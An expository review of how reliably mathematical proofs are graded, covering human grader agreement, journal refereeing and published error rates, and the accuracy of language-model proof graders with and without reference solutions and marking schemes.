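*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) contains verdicts on 5,062 proofs. About a tenth of the proofs were graded by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Judges found 43% of the whole corpus correct. If the doubly graded proofs had the same mix, that agreement corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.80. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea et al., 2026), three people graded answers to 11 graduate problems in graph theory. Each gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and then decided separately whether to count the answer as correct, so two graders could both give a proof 0.5 and still reach opposite verdicts.

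Ma and colleagues tested their graders on ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs. ProofBench uses a looser criterion that treats scores of 6 and 7 as agreement even if only one grader saw a gap.

All of these figures are well above the 73% from Loughborough, probably in part because of calibration, in which graders mark some proofs in advance, compare their marks and agree on rules for doubtful cases. Dekoninck and colleagues had four judges grade about 300 proofs in a pilot, with roughly 35% graded twice, and then refined the written instructions, which defined what a correct proof may omit. Afterwards, most remaining disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, which clearer instructions could not prevent. The ProofBench experts also had a calibration phase and worked from a marking scheme for each problem. Ma and colleagues say in their slides that partial credit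 is "highly subjective and inconsistent" without such a scheme.

Calibrating graders removes disagreement about standards by giving them all one standard, as an IMO marking scheme does. So high agreement within a project doesn't show that mathematicians elsewhere would give the same verdicts.

Discussion after grading can correct a missed error, because the grader who saw it can point it out, but a confident grader may also talk a colleague out of a sound objection. As with olympiad marks, agreement is best measured before the discussion. The ProofBench experts discussed their disagreements, but only 41% of the proofs had more than one grader.

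### Errors in the experts' labels

Researchers usually treat the expert's verdict, or label, as the truth when they test a model grader. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often it is wrong. Suppose each judge errs on a share p of proofs, independently of the other. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. The estimate is likely to be too low, because judges' errors are not independent. A subtle error that deceives one judge is more likely to deceive the next, and the two then agree on a wrong verdict. For much of the project the judges could also see a language model's list of possible problems in the proof, so an error missing from the list may have escaped both of them.

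Take 200 proofs, and suppose the expert labels 10 of them wrongly. A perfect model grader would disagree with the expert on those 10 and appear to have an error rate of 5%. Now suppose a model grader is wrong on 20 proofs, a true error rate of 10%. Its measured error rate depends on how far its mistakes coincide with the expert's:

| Proofs that both get wrong | Disagreements | Measured error rate |
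|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 15% |
| 1, as expected if errors are independent | 9 + 19 = 28 | 14% |
| 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 5% |

The last grader looks as good as the perfect one, although it is wrong twice as often as the expert.

Label errors distort a grader's measured true positive rate more when valid proofs are rare. Suppose that only 20 of the 200 proofs are valid and that the expert still mislabels 5% of the valid proofs and 5% of the invalid ones. The expert then accepts 19 valid proofs and 9 invalid ones. A perfect grader accepts only 19 of these 28, so its measured true positive rate is 68% instead of 100%. A researcher might conclude that the grader is much too strict.

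Another expert could recheck every proof on which the grader and the label differ. In the first example, this would uncover 9 of the 10 wrong labels if the errors are independent, but none if the grader shares all the original expert's mistakes.

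## How journals referee proofs, and how many errors get through

A mathematics journal usually sends a paper to a single referee, who has no marking scheme and is checking a theorem that may be false. Editors told Greiffenhagen that checking a proof takes so long that a second report would waste effort, although leading journals ask for more than one on important results. These journals often ask senior mathematicians for quick opinions on whether the result matters and, if those are favourable, have a younger mathematician check the proof.

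### What referees check

Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that they spend eight to ten hours refereeing an average paper. One considered 50 hours not unusual, and another had once worked on nothing else for about six weeks. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines require referees to be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate, but not to verify every line. All the interviewees held the author primarily responsible for correctness. One said the author was 100% responsible and the referee 85%.

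Editors disagree about how much checking to expect. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 editors, of whom 13 replied. Of the eleven who answered the question about proofs, six wanted referees to check all proofs in detail and five wanted them to check some, though one of the six admitted to being happy with a referee who checked some. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of mid-level journals. These figures are the impressions of a few editors, who often never learn what a referee missed, so they can't be converted into an error rate.

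Geist and colleagues also measured how closely referees agree. They used conferences because these collect several reports on each paper. Cohen's kappa was 0.78 at a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where papers also consist largely of proofs. It averaged 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences.

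These figures can't show that referees of proofs agree more because correctness is objective. Löwe (2022) explains why with a simple model in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*. Referees reject papers for being dull as well as wrong. Suppose that 10% of submissions contain a fatal error, that every referee spots every fatal error, and that referees otherwise recommend acceptance at random half the time. Two referees agree on all the flawed papers and on half of the others, so A = 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Each accepts 45% of papers, so C = 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and κ = 0.045/0.495 ≈ 0.09. In this model, referees who never miss an error agree less than the neuroscientists and information scientists did on average.

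### How referees decide where to look

Few referees read a proof from start to finish. Greiffenhagen's interviewees look for the main structure of the argument, then spend their time on the steps they wouldn't know how to do themselves. One said that an expert reading a 70-page paper on a well-known problem might start at page 37, knowing from earlier attempts where the difficulty has to be. Steps that look routine get much less attention. Another interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believed the second part because it was plausible.

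Referees also compare a paper with what they already know. They become suspicious if a lemma doesn't fit with other results, if a theorem seems too strong, or if the methods seem too weak to prove it. The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and, in Greiffenhagen's summary, likewise found that referees mostly check in detail the results that surprise them. They accept a gap if experts can see it and still be convinced. A referee can also expose a false lemma by trying it on an example, as some of the mathematicians in Weber's study did with short arguments.

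At most mathematics journals, the referee knows who wrote the paper. Referees give the benefit of the doubt to authors whose work has stood up for years, but not to new PhDs. This trust is limited to an author's own field, and an author can become known for sloppy papers. One editor in the survey by Geist and colleagues thought that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, but insisted on a full check of good results from less known authors. Relying on reputation saves time, but it makes a strong mathematician's subtle errors among the most likely to get through.

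Referees can also miss errors when a proof relies on theorems from other papers. *Mathematical Proofs in Practice* (Frans and Kosolosky, 2014) uses the mathematician Philip Davis's term "splicing" for citing a theorem and leaving readers to verify that its conditions hold. Even a referee who verifies the conditions may not check the cited theorem's proof, so a paper can be wrong even if its own reasoning is sound.

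Greiffenhagen's interviewees rarely found fatal errors. More often they got stuck on a step and couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the author or with themselves. One referee wrote in a second report, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" Authors can usually fill in the missing reasoning, but not always. Nick Katz, a referee of Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed Wiles questions about it. Wiles answered them easily until one uncovered a fundamental flaw, which Katz hadn't noticed when he attended Wiles's earlier lectures on the proof. Wiles and Richard Taylor found a way around the flaw in 1994.

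A report can mislead if the referee stops before reaching such a step. A commentary from Washington University in St. Louis discusses a conscientious referee who recommended "minor revisions" before fully examining the proof. Authors and editors take that recommendation to mean that someone has checked the core mathematics and found it sound.

### Twelve referees for the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of Samuel Ferguson. It reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to several thousand configurations and used a computer to rule out any that might be denser. The submission was about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

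The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They ran a seminar on the proof and tested many of its claims, some of which took weeks to confirm. Every claim they tested held up. After about four years, Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor at the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof.

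The 99% figure expressed the referees' confidence, not a measured success rate. They had checked samples of the argument and found no errors, which is good evidence that errors were rare but can't rule out one in a part they hadn't checked. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006. Hales led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014.

As a reader, Hales has faced the same difficulty. Geist and colleagues quote him on a fundamental theorem that Frederick Almgren proved in a 1,728-page preprint. Hales wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing the theorem, since he would be lucky to work through the proof in a year.

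### How many published proofs are wrong

One way to estimate the error rate is to count published corrections, as Joseph Grcar did in *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature*. Grcar found low correction rates in mathematics but saw no reason to think that mathematicians make fewer errors than other researchers. Grcar suggests that a culture of perfection may discourage them from discussing mistakes. The blog post *Errors in mathematics literature* (2013) quotes Grcar's conclusion. The blogger and a collaborator were still finding mistakes in one of their own papers ten years after publishing it, and had not finished their list of corrections.

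A correction appears only if somebody notices the error and a journal publishes a notice. Suppose that 20% of papers contain a serious error, that readers notice a quarter of these errors, and that a fifth of the noticed errors lead to a correction. The correction rate is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1%, a twentieth of the true error rate. Journals may also be reluctant to act, as Stoimenow (2022) argues from cases in which people questioned published mathematics. However, some corrections concern only slips, so a correction rate does not count only invalid proofs.

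Retractions are a narrower measure because a journal must formally withdraw the paper, which can take years. A list of faulty proofs kept by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein includes Daniel Biss's 2017 retraction of a 2002 paper. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism and duplicate publication, so the number of retractions doesn't show how many proofs failed.

Some widely repeated error rates come only from people's recollections. In 1972 Davis recalled that a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that reviews published papers, had said "somewhat in jest" that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Gwern Branwen's collection of cases, *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, includes Richard Hamming's report that Ralph Boas, who had edited the same journal, said most new results are true but perhaps half the proofs are plainly wrong. Both remarks may come from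 the same person, so they shouldn't count as independent estimates.

Collections of errors show that errors happen but not how often. Maurice Lecat's 1935 book lists 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians but doesn't include how many correct papers they wrote. Collectors also hear more about famous people and dramatic failures. The closest thing to a sample of carefully read papers is small. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) reports that 28 of 84 papers one algebraist had reviewed contained serious errors, and 11 of those had an incorrect result.

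Language models can screen far more papers. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an AI system on papers from arXiv, a preprint server where authors can post work before a journal referees it. The system reported errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis, and 3.6% of 446 on geometric topology. For category theory, Rivin gives 6.1% in some places and 0% in others.

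These figures measure how often the system objected to a paper. Rivin doesn't report how many of the objections experts confirmed, and one of the published examples is mistaken. The system rejected a claim by Leonhard Euler about sums of powers of x, offering a counterexample with exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. It described the gaps between these exponents as unbounded, but they are never larger than 2. The system could be reporting false errors or missing real ones, so its figures are neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true error rate.

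It is therefore plausible that a third of papers in one area of algebra contain serious errors, but nobody has a reliable figure for mathematics as a whole.

### False theorems and faulty proofs

Branwen concludes that faulty proofs of true theorems are much more common than false theorems, and Lamport's small sample suggests the same. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota told a story in which the publishers of David Hilbert's collected papers found many errors in them and hired Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years making corrections. Rota said that only one paper, a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis, was beyond repair, and that the other theorems survived without major changes.

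Hilbert is not a typical author, and few papers get three years of repair work. But faulty proofs of true theorems are harder to catch, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. Such proofs are probably underrepresented among known errors, which would strengthen Branwen's conclusion.

False theorems can do more damage. Bernstein's list includes Phillip Rogaway's 2004 security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that later became part of an international standard. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and described practical attacks on OCB2.

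Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, made both kinds of error and described them in a 2014 essay. The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93 on motivic cohomology, a theory that applies ideas from topology to shapes defined by polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and Voevodsky published the corrected argument in 2006.

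The second error was in a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1991. They claimed that a fairly simple kind of algebraic structure could represent every topological space, if spaces that can be continuously deformed into each other count as the same. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that this could not be true. Simpson had not located the mistake in their proof, so it was unclear which side was wrong. The two had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Other mathematicians avoided using the theorem, but nobody pressed Kapranov and Voevodsky to settle the matter. Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

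Voevodsky blamed a system of trust based on reputation. He wrote that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. This fits what Greiffenhagen's interviewees said about refereeing, although both of Voevodsky's errors survived for years after publication or wide circulation, when many people besides referees could have found them.

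### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis defended mathematicians' reliance on each other and argued against the idea that formal verification would make computer programs as trustworthy as theorems. They pointed out that mathematicians hear about a theorem from colleagues, rework the proof in their own terms, generalise it, use it elsewhere and connect it to other results. Mathematicians believe the theorem because it survives all this, not because somebody has derived it formally. A long and tedious verification of a program goes through no such process, because nobody wants to read it.

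There is good evidence that the process catches errors. Editors told Greiffenhagen that mistakes usually come to light when somebody, often the author, tries to use a result. While correcting the printer's proofs of a paper that *Inventiones Mathematicae* had accepted, one interviewee found a fatal error that the referee had missed. Someone else proved the theorem two years later. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that experts check a proof in different ways depending on their background, so several readers can do more than one reader can. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a million dollars for solving a Millennium Prize problem only after the solution has been published, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

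But most papers don't get this much attention. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis themselves cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and added that most are ignored. Their argument explains why mathematicians can trust a famous theorem that many people have reworked, but it gives little reason to trust a paper that only its referee has read.

Even heavy use may not expose a faulty proof. Mathematicians who apply a lemma normally rely on its statement without rechecking its proof. A false statement may eventually contradict another result, but if the statement is true, its applications will hold however bad the proof is. Voevodsky's lemma was false, yet every application could be repaired, and nobody reported a problem. Deligne's presence mattered because he was checking the argument as well as its consequences.

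### What fluent machine-written proofs may hide

Referees take some of their cues from the author and the writing. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees becomes suspicious when the level of detail suddenly changes or a passage seems careless, because the author may have been less sure of that part. A language model can write a wrong step as smoothly and in as much detail as the correct steps around it. It can also imitate the arguments that referees recognise as routine and tend to skip.

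The author's name may also become less useful for judging whether a proof is correct. Referees trust experienced authors partly because those authors have a reputation to lose and understand the paper better than anyone else. If a model wrote the proof, the person submitting it may not have checked it or be able to answer questions about it. This is a practical problem when AI-written manuscripts arrive in large numbers, as they did in 2026.

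Other warning signs don't depend on the prose. Referees can still ask whether a theorem is too strong for its methods, test a lemma on examples, and, if they are experts, go straight to the place where earlier attempts failed. With machine-written proofs, they would do better to rely on these checks than on how confident or polished the text seems. They would also need to read more of the steps that look routine, which the usual eight to ten hours leave little time for.

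## How a language model grades a proof, and what reference solutions add

Language models that grade proofs are often general-purpose models that work from written instructions, with no special training in grading. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could grade an olympiad proof for about 16 cents, and a cheaper open model could do it for less than a fifth of a cent. A grader's accuracy depends heavily on whether it also has a correct proof to compare with and a marking scheme.

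### From prompt to score

Ma and colleagues compared grader designs in detail. Each grader receives the problem, the proof and instructions, and may also receive a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. The model writes an analysis of the proof, a list of specific errors and a whole-number score from 0 to 7, in a fixed format that a program can read. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the model has only general descriptions of the scores. A 3 or 4 means partial progress with errors or missing steps that make the proof invalid, and a 5 or 6 means a largely correct proof with minor issues.

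When Ma and colleagues give the model both a reference solution and a marking scheme, they normally tell it to put mathematical validity first and treat the scheme as guidance. If a proof takes an unexpected approach, they tell the model to match its steps to the items in the scheme that play the same logical role, and to give credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it.

A single-pass grader does all this in one call to the model. A model may give the same proof different scores on different calls, so an averaged grader repeats the call and takes the mean, median or most common score. A staged grader divides the work between calls. In one design, the model first decides whether the proof is valid and lists its errors, then uses the list to choose a score in a second call. In another, the model grades the proof, criticises its own assessment and then gives a final score.

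### ProofBench and one of its marking schemes

Ma and colleagues tested these designs on ProofBench, whose 145 problems come from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USA Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, 435 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. Experts then scored the proofs using the schemes. The average score was 2.38 and the median was 1, so most proofs were far from complete.

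The second problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows what a grading scheme contains. Let P be a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0, and let k be a positive integer smaller than n. Suppose every polynomial of degree k with real coefficients that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four steps:

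1. Keep k + 1 of the roots and discard the others. Anything that divides the smaller polynomial also divides P, so it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1. Write P(x) = (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ), where the numbers rᵢ are distinct and nonzero.
2. Leaving out one factor at a time gives n polynomials P₁, …, Pₙ of degree k, and each must have a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients are not zero, which leaves only n − 2 positions. So two of the polynomials, say P₁ and P₂, have a zero in the same position, the coefficient of xᵐ.
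3. Let Q be the product of the factors other than x + r₁ and x + r₂, and let bⱼ be its coefficient of xʲ. Since P₁ = (x + r₂)Q and P₂ = (x + r₁)Q, we have r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0. Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)bₘ = 0, so bₘ = 0 and therefore bₘ₋₁ = 0.
4. A polynomial with distinct real roots cannot have two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero. By Rolle's theorem, its derivative has a root between each pair of neighbouring roots, so all its derivatives have distinct real roots too. But if we differentiate Q m − 1 times, the constant term and the coefficient of x are both zero, which makes 0 a repeated root.

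The scheme gives one point for the first step and two for each of the others. It caps the total at 6 if the proof doesn't justify the reduction in step 1, at 5 if the lemma in step 4 is flawed, and at 3 if the proof stops after step 2. It deducts one point for a minor gap, such as never using r₁ ≠ r₂. If r₁ and r₂ were equal, the two equations in step 3 would be identical and would not force bₘ to be zero. The scheme gives no points for working through examples, naming theorems or observing that the roots are nonzero.

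Suppose a proof completes the first three steps and asserts the fourth without proving it. It gets 5 under the scheme. A grader with only the general descriptions might give it 3 or 4, because a missing step makes the proof invalid, or 6, because the missing lemma is true and fairly well known. Whoever wrote the scheme chose how much the lemma is worth, and a grader can't work that out from the mathematics.

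### What the aids changed

Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders, each with four combinations of aids. The table gives the mean absolute error, with the bias in brackets. The bias is the average of the model's score minus the expert's.

| Grader | No aids | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
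| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Without aids, every model scored proofs too high. Even DeepSeek-R1, given only a marking scheme, was more accurate than o3 without aids. This comparison suggests that the choice of model and the aids matter about equally, at least among the five stronger models, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more.

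A reference solution alone helped much less, and DeepSeek-R1 hardly benefited. A reference solution contains one complete proof but doesn't show how many points part of it is worth. A grader may also see progress in a failed proof just because it uses the same terms and lemmas as the reference. *QED-Nano* (2026) found that adding a reference made a small grader's scores slightly worse, although that test compared the grader with Gemini 3 Pro instead of human experts. In contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the reference answer was the most important part of the marking standard for open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. This may be because an examination's answer key determines more of what counts as correct than a single proof does for an olympiad problem.

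Five of the six models had larger errors with both the reference solution and the scheme than with the scheme alone. The reference solution may not be the cause, because graders with both aids were allowed to depart from the scheme, while graders with only the scheme had to follow it exactly. When Ma and colleagues gave three of the models both aids with strict instructions, the errors were 1.10 for o3, 1.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for o4-mini, all close to their errors with the scheme alone. So a reference solution seems to add little once a grader has a scheme. Being allowed to depart from the scheme helped o3, which had been too harsh, but made the other two, which were already too generous, even more generous.

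The aids help most with weak proofs. Ma and colleagues compared o3's scores with and without both aids. Proofs that scored 0 to 2 with the aids scored 1.7 points higher on average without them, while those that scored 5 to 7 with the aids scored 0.8 points lower. On problems that o3 could not solve, its scores without the aids were too high by 1.4 points on average. For one Putnam problem, o3 without the aids labeled a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the aids, it detected that a key inequality fails when certain numbers are larger than 1, and gave the proof 1. The researchers read the 20 proofs with the largest differences between the two scores and found that 80% were sophisticated in presentation but had fundamental logical errors.

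Part of the improvement comes from giving the model the same scheme that the experts used. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new schemes with the same prompt, o3's error with both aids rose from 0.96 to 1.16, and with schemes that o3 wrote, it rose to 1.20. So nearly 30% of the gain over grading without aids disappears when the grader and the experts use different schemes, even if both schemes are reasonable. This fits the evidence on human graders, who agree more closely when they share a standard.

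### Averaged and staged graders

ProofGrader, the design that Ma and colleagues recommend, runs o3 five times with both aids and combines the scores. A single run had an average error of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for the median of five runs and 0.94 for the mean. The gain is small for five times the compute, though combining runs also protects against an unlucky one. ProofGrader was about as likely to be too generous as too harsh, with scores more than one point too high on 10.8% of proofs and more than one point too low on 12.2%.

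The staged designs did no better overall. Finding a proof's errors before scoring it reduced o4-mini's grading error from 1.37 to 1.25 but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Having the models criticise their own assessments improved o3's grading slightly but not o4-mini's.

A more elaborate staged grader, MABGrader, comes from Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* The model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible scores. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of the scores is, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. After the judge has rated every score once, a program chooses the score g to rate next by finding the largest value of

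(average rating of g) + c√(2 ln t / N_g),

where t is the number of the round, N_g is how often the judge has already rated g, and c is a constant. The first term favours scores that have done well so far, and the second favours scores that the judge has seldom rated. This concentrates the work on the plausible scores without dismissing one because of a single bad rating.

MABGrader's error was 14% lower than ProofGrader's on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad. Ospanov and colleagues made these solutions by inserting errors into correct proofs, so the result may not hold for errors that models make on their own. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the two experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

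### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

A grader can also improve a model's results by picking the best of several attempts. To test this, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. For each problem, each grader then chose the proof it had scored highest, or the earliest of these if there was a tie.

The proofs that ProofGrader chose had an average expert score of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a grader that only labelled proofs valid or invalid. Always choosing the proof that the experts scored highest would have given 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the best possible choice.

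The binary grader did badly partly because it gave many proofs the same label and could not choose between them. Ma and colleagues describe a proof for the fourth problem of IMO 2025 that an expert scored 6. A grader using the full scale also gave it 6, but a binary grader rejected it for an incorrect inequality and a false side claim. If the other 15 attempts were much worse, the binary grader would still rate this one the same as them.

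ProofGrader also did better than two methods that compare proofs in pairs, a knockout tournament and comparing every proof with every other. With 16 proofs, the tournament needs 15 comparisons and the full set of pairs needs 120, while ProofGrader needs 80 runs of the model.

The best of 16 proofs may still be invalid. Choosing the best proof every time would give an average score of only 4.62, so for many problems o3 had probably not written a complete proof in any of its 16 attempts.

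### RefGrader: matching a proof to the nearest solution

Many olympiad problems have several known solutions, and a reference is more useful if it takes the same approach as the proof. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected large numbers of solutions from an online forum and built a grader that uses them in five steps, each a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. Sort the reference solutions into groups that use similar ideas.
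2. Find the group closest to the proof.
3. Break that solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide 7 points among the steps to make a marking scheme.
5. Look for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and score it with the scheme.

The sorting, analysis and scheme-writing don't depend on the proof, so a grader can do them once per problem and reuse the results.

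Mahdavi and colleagues tested this on model-written solutions to the 2025 IMO and USA olympiad. With one call and no aids, Gemini's scores had a mean absolute error of 2.32, while giving every proof the average score would have produced an error of only 1.87. Gemini's scores still had a correlation of 0.66 with the experts' scores, because it could distinguish complete proofs from incomplete ones. Its errors came from almost never scoring a proof below 3, however little the proof had achieved.

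Adding the matched reference solution reduced the error only to 2.27, but the full five steps reduced it to 1.49. Giving points for proving specific intermediate statements, or equivalent ones, rather than for following the reference's steps reduced it further, to 1.26. On a second set, of 90 solutions to problems proposed for the IMO, the single call had an error of 1.76, the matched reference reduced it to 1.58, and the best scheme reduced it to 1.19.

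These results support ProofBench's finding that schemes help more than reference solutions do. They also show that a scheme can help even if it isn't the one the experts used, since RefGrader writes its own.

### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, report results that look much better. They built the IMO-Bench tests while preparing Google DeepMind's system for IMO 2025. One of these tests, IMO-ProofBench, is separate from Ma and colleagues' ProofBench and has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Its grader, ProofAutoGrader, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines for that problem, and allows only the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7. ProofAutoGrader and experts both graded proofs from 14 models, and the models' average scores from the two correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems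 and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

A grader can achieve such correlations while often being wrong about individual proofs. Imagine a grader that is wrong by exactly two points on every proof, at random too high or too low. Over 30 problems most of these errors cancel, and a model's average is typically wrong by only 2/√30 ≈ 0.37 points. The experts' average scores for the models varied much more than that. On the advanced problems they ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points out of 7, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.15. The expected correlation between the two sets of averages is therefore about

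1.15 / √(1.15² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.95,

although this grader has not scored a single proof correctly. The errors would not cancel if the grader consistently favoured one model's style.

The correlation also depends on which models are tested. It was 0.87 on 170 internal Google DeepMind systems, perhaps because many were similar in ability, so small errors could change their ranking.

In one of its mistakes, ProofAutoGrader accepted an invalid step in a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The solver correctly noted that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt, then substituted this into the condition to conclude that eight times the fourth root is at least xyzt. But if A is at least B and A is also at least C, it doesn't follow that B is at least C. For x = 100 and y = z = t = 1, the condition holds because 206 is more than 100,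 but eight times the fourth root of 100 is only about 25. The expert gave the proof 0.

A third test, IMO-GradingBench, measures verdicts on single proofs. It has 1,000 expert-graded proofs, divided roughly equally among correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. The grader must assign each proof to one of these groups after seeing only the problem and the proof. The best model, o3, chose the right group for 54.0% of the proofs, while random guessing would be right for about 25%. Luong and colleagues think this result is weaker than ProofAutoGrader's both because the verdicts are not averaged and because the grader isn't given anything beyond the problem and the proof.

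Grayzel later gave newer models 200 of these proofs with reference solutions, but without the specific guidelines, and measured only how often they agreed with the expert on whether a proof deserved at least 6. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% and the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B on 87.5%, although Claude's scores ranked the proofs more accurately. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 54%, because choosing between two groups is easier than between four. They suggest that a reference may be enough for a cheap model to make a pass-or-fail decision, although Grayzel did not test the same models without one.

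### Unexpected routes and missing references

A proof can be valid even if it looks nothing like the reference. For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues told their human graders to judge whether the argument was sound, not whether it resembled the reference, and to give full credit for a complete proof by any method. Model graders often receive similar instructions but may not follow them. ProofAutoGrader gave 0 to a geometry proof that used an unfamiliar method and included a lemma that was false as stated. The lemma was easy to prove once a missing condition was added, and the expert gave the proof 6. The case doesn't show whether the unfamiliar method or the false lemma led to the zero.

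Experiments in other subjects give clearer evidence that models defer to a reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that official solutions reduced every model's marking error in school and textbook physics, but that when given deliberately wrong solutions, the models gave almost no marks to some correct answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a model judging summaries of articles tended to report accurate sentences as unsupported if a reference summary didn't mention them, even when it also had the article. A proof grader could similarly report a valid lemma as unsupported if the reference doesn't use it.

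Marking schemes written by models can make this worse, because they tend to follow the official solution. In another olympiad, the human scheme for a problem about bounds gave more credit for proving stronger bounds. The schemes that models wrote for Ma and colleagues gave credit for steps in the official proof, so a student who proved a useful weaker bound by another method could get nothing. The experts' most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. ProofGrader also sometimes gave high scores to proofs that matched the scheme section by section even though their central claim was false.

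An open problem has no reference solution, and any marking scheme would have to guess which partial results matter. The grader then has to work without aids, which is how the models in these tests were least accurate, and o3 was especially generous on problems it couldn't solve. Newer models can solve many more problems and should be able to follow more arguments unaided. But Mahdavi and colleagues point out that a model that can solve a problem can't always grade someone else's attempt, because it may not know whether that approach can be completed. Grayzel doesn't claim that cheap graders would do as well without a reference. Even when three cheap graders had a reference and all accepted a proof, experts had failed about one in seven of those proofs.

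## What language-model graders get wrong

In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues) found that models were too generous when grading model-written proofs for the 2025 USA olympiad problems. Two people had also scored each proof independently.

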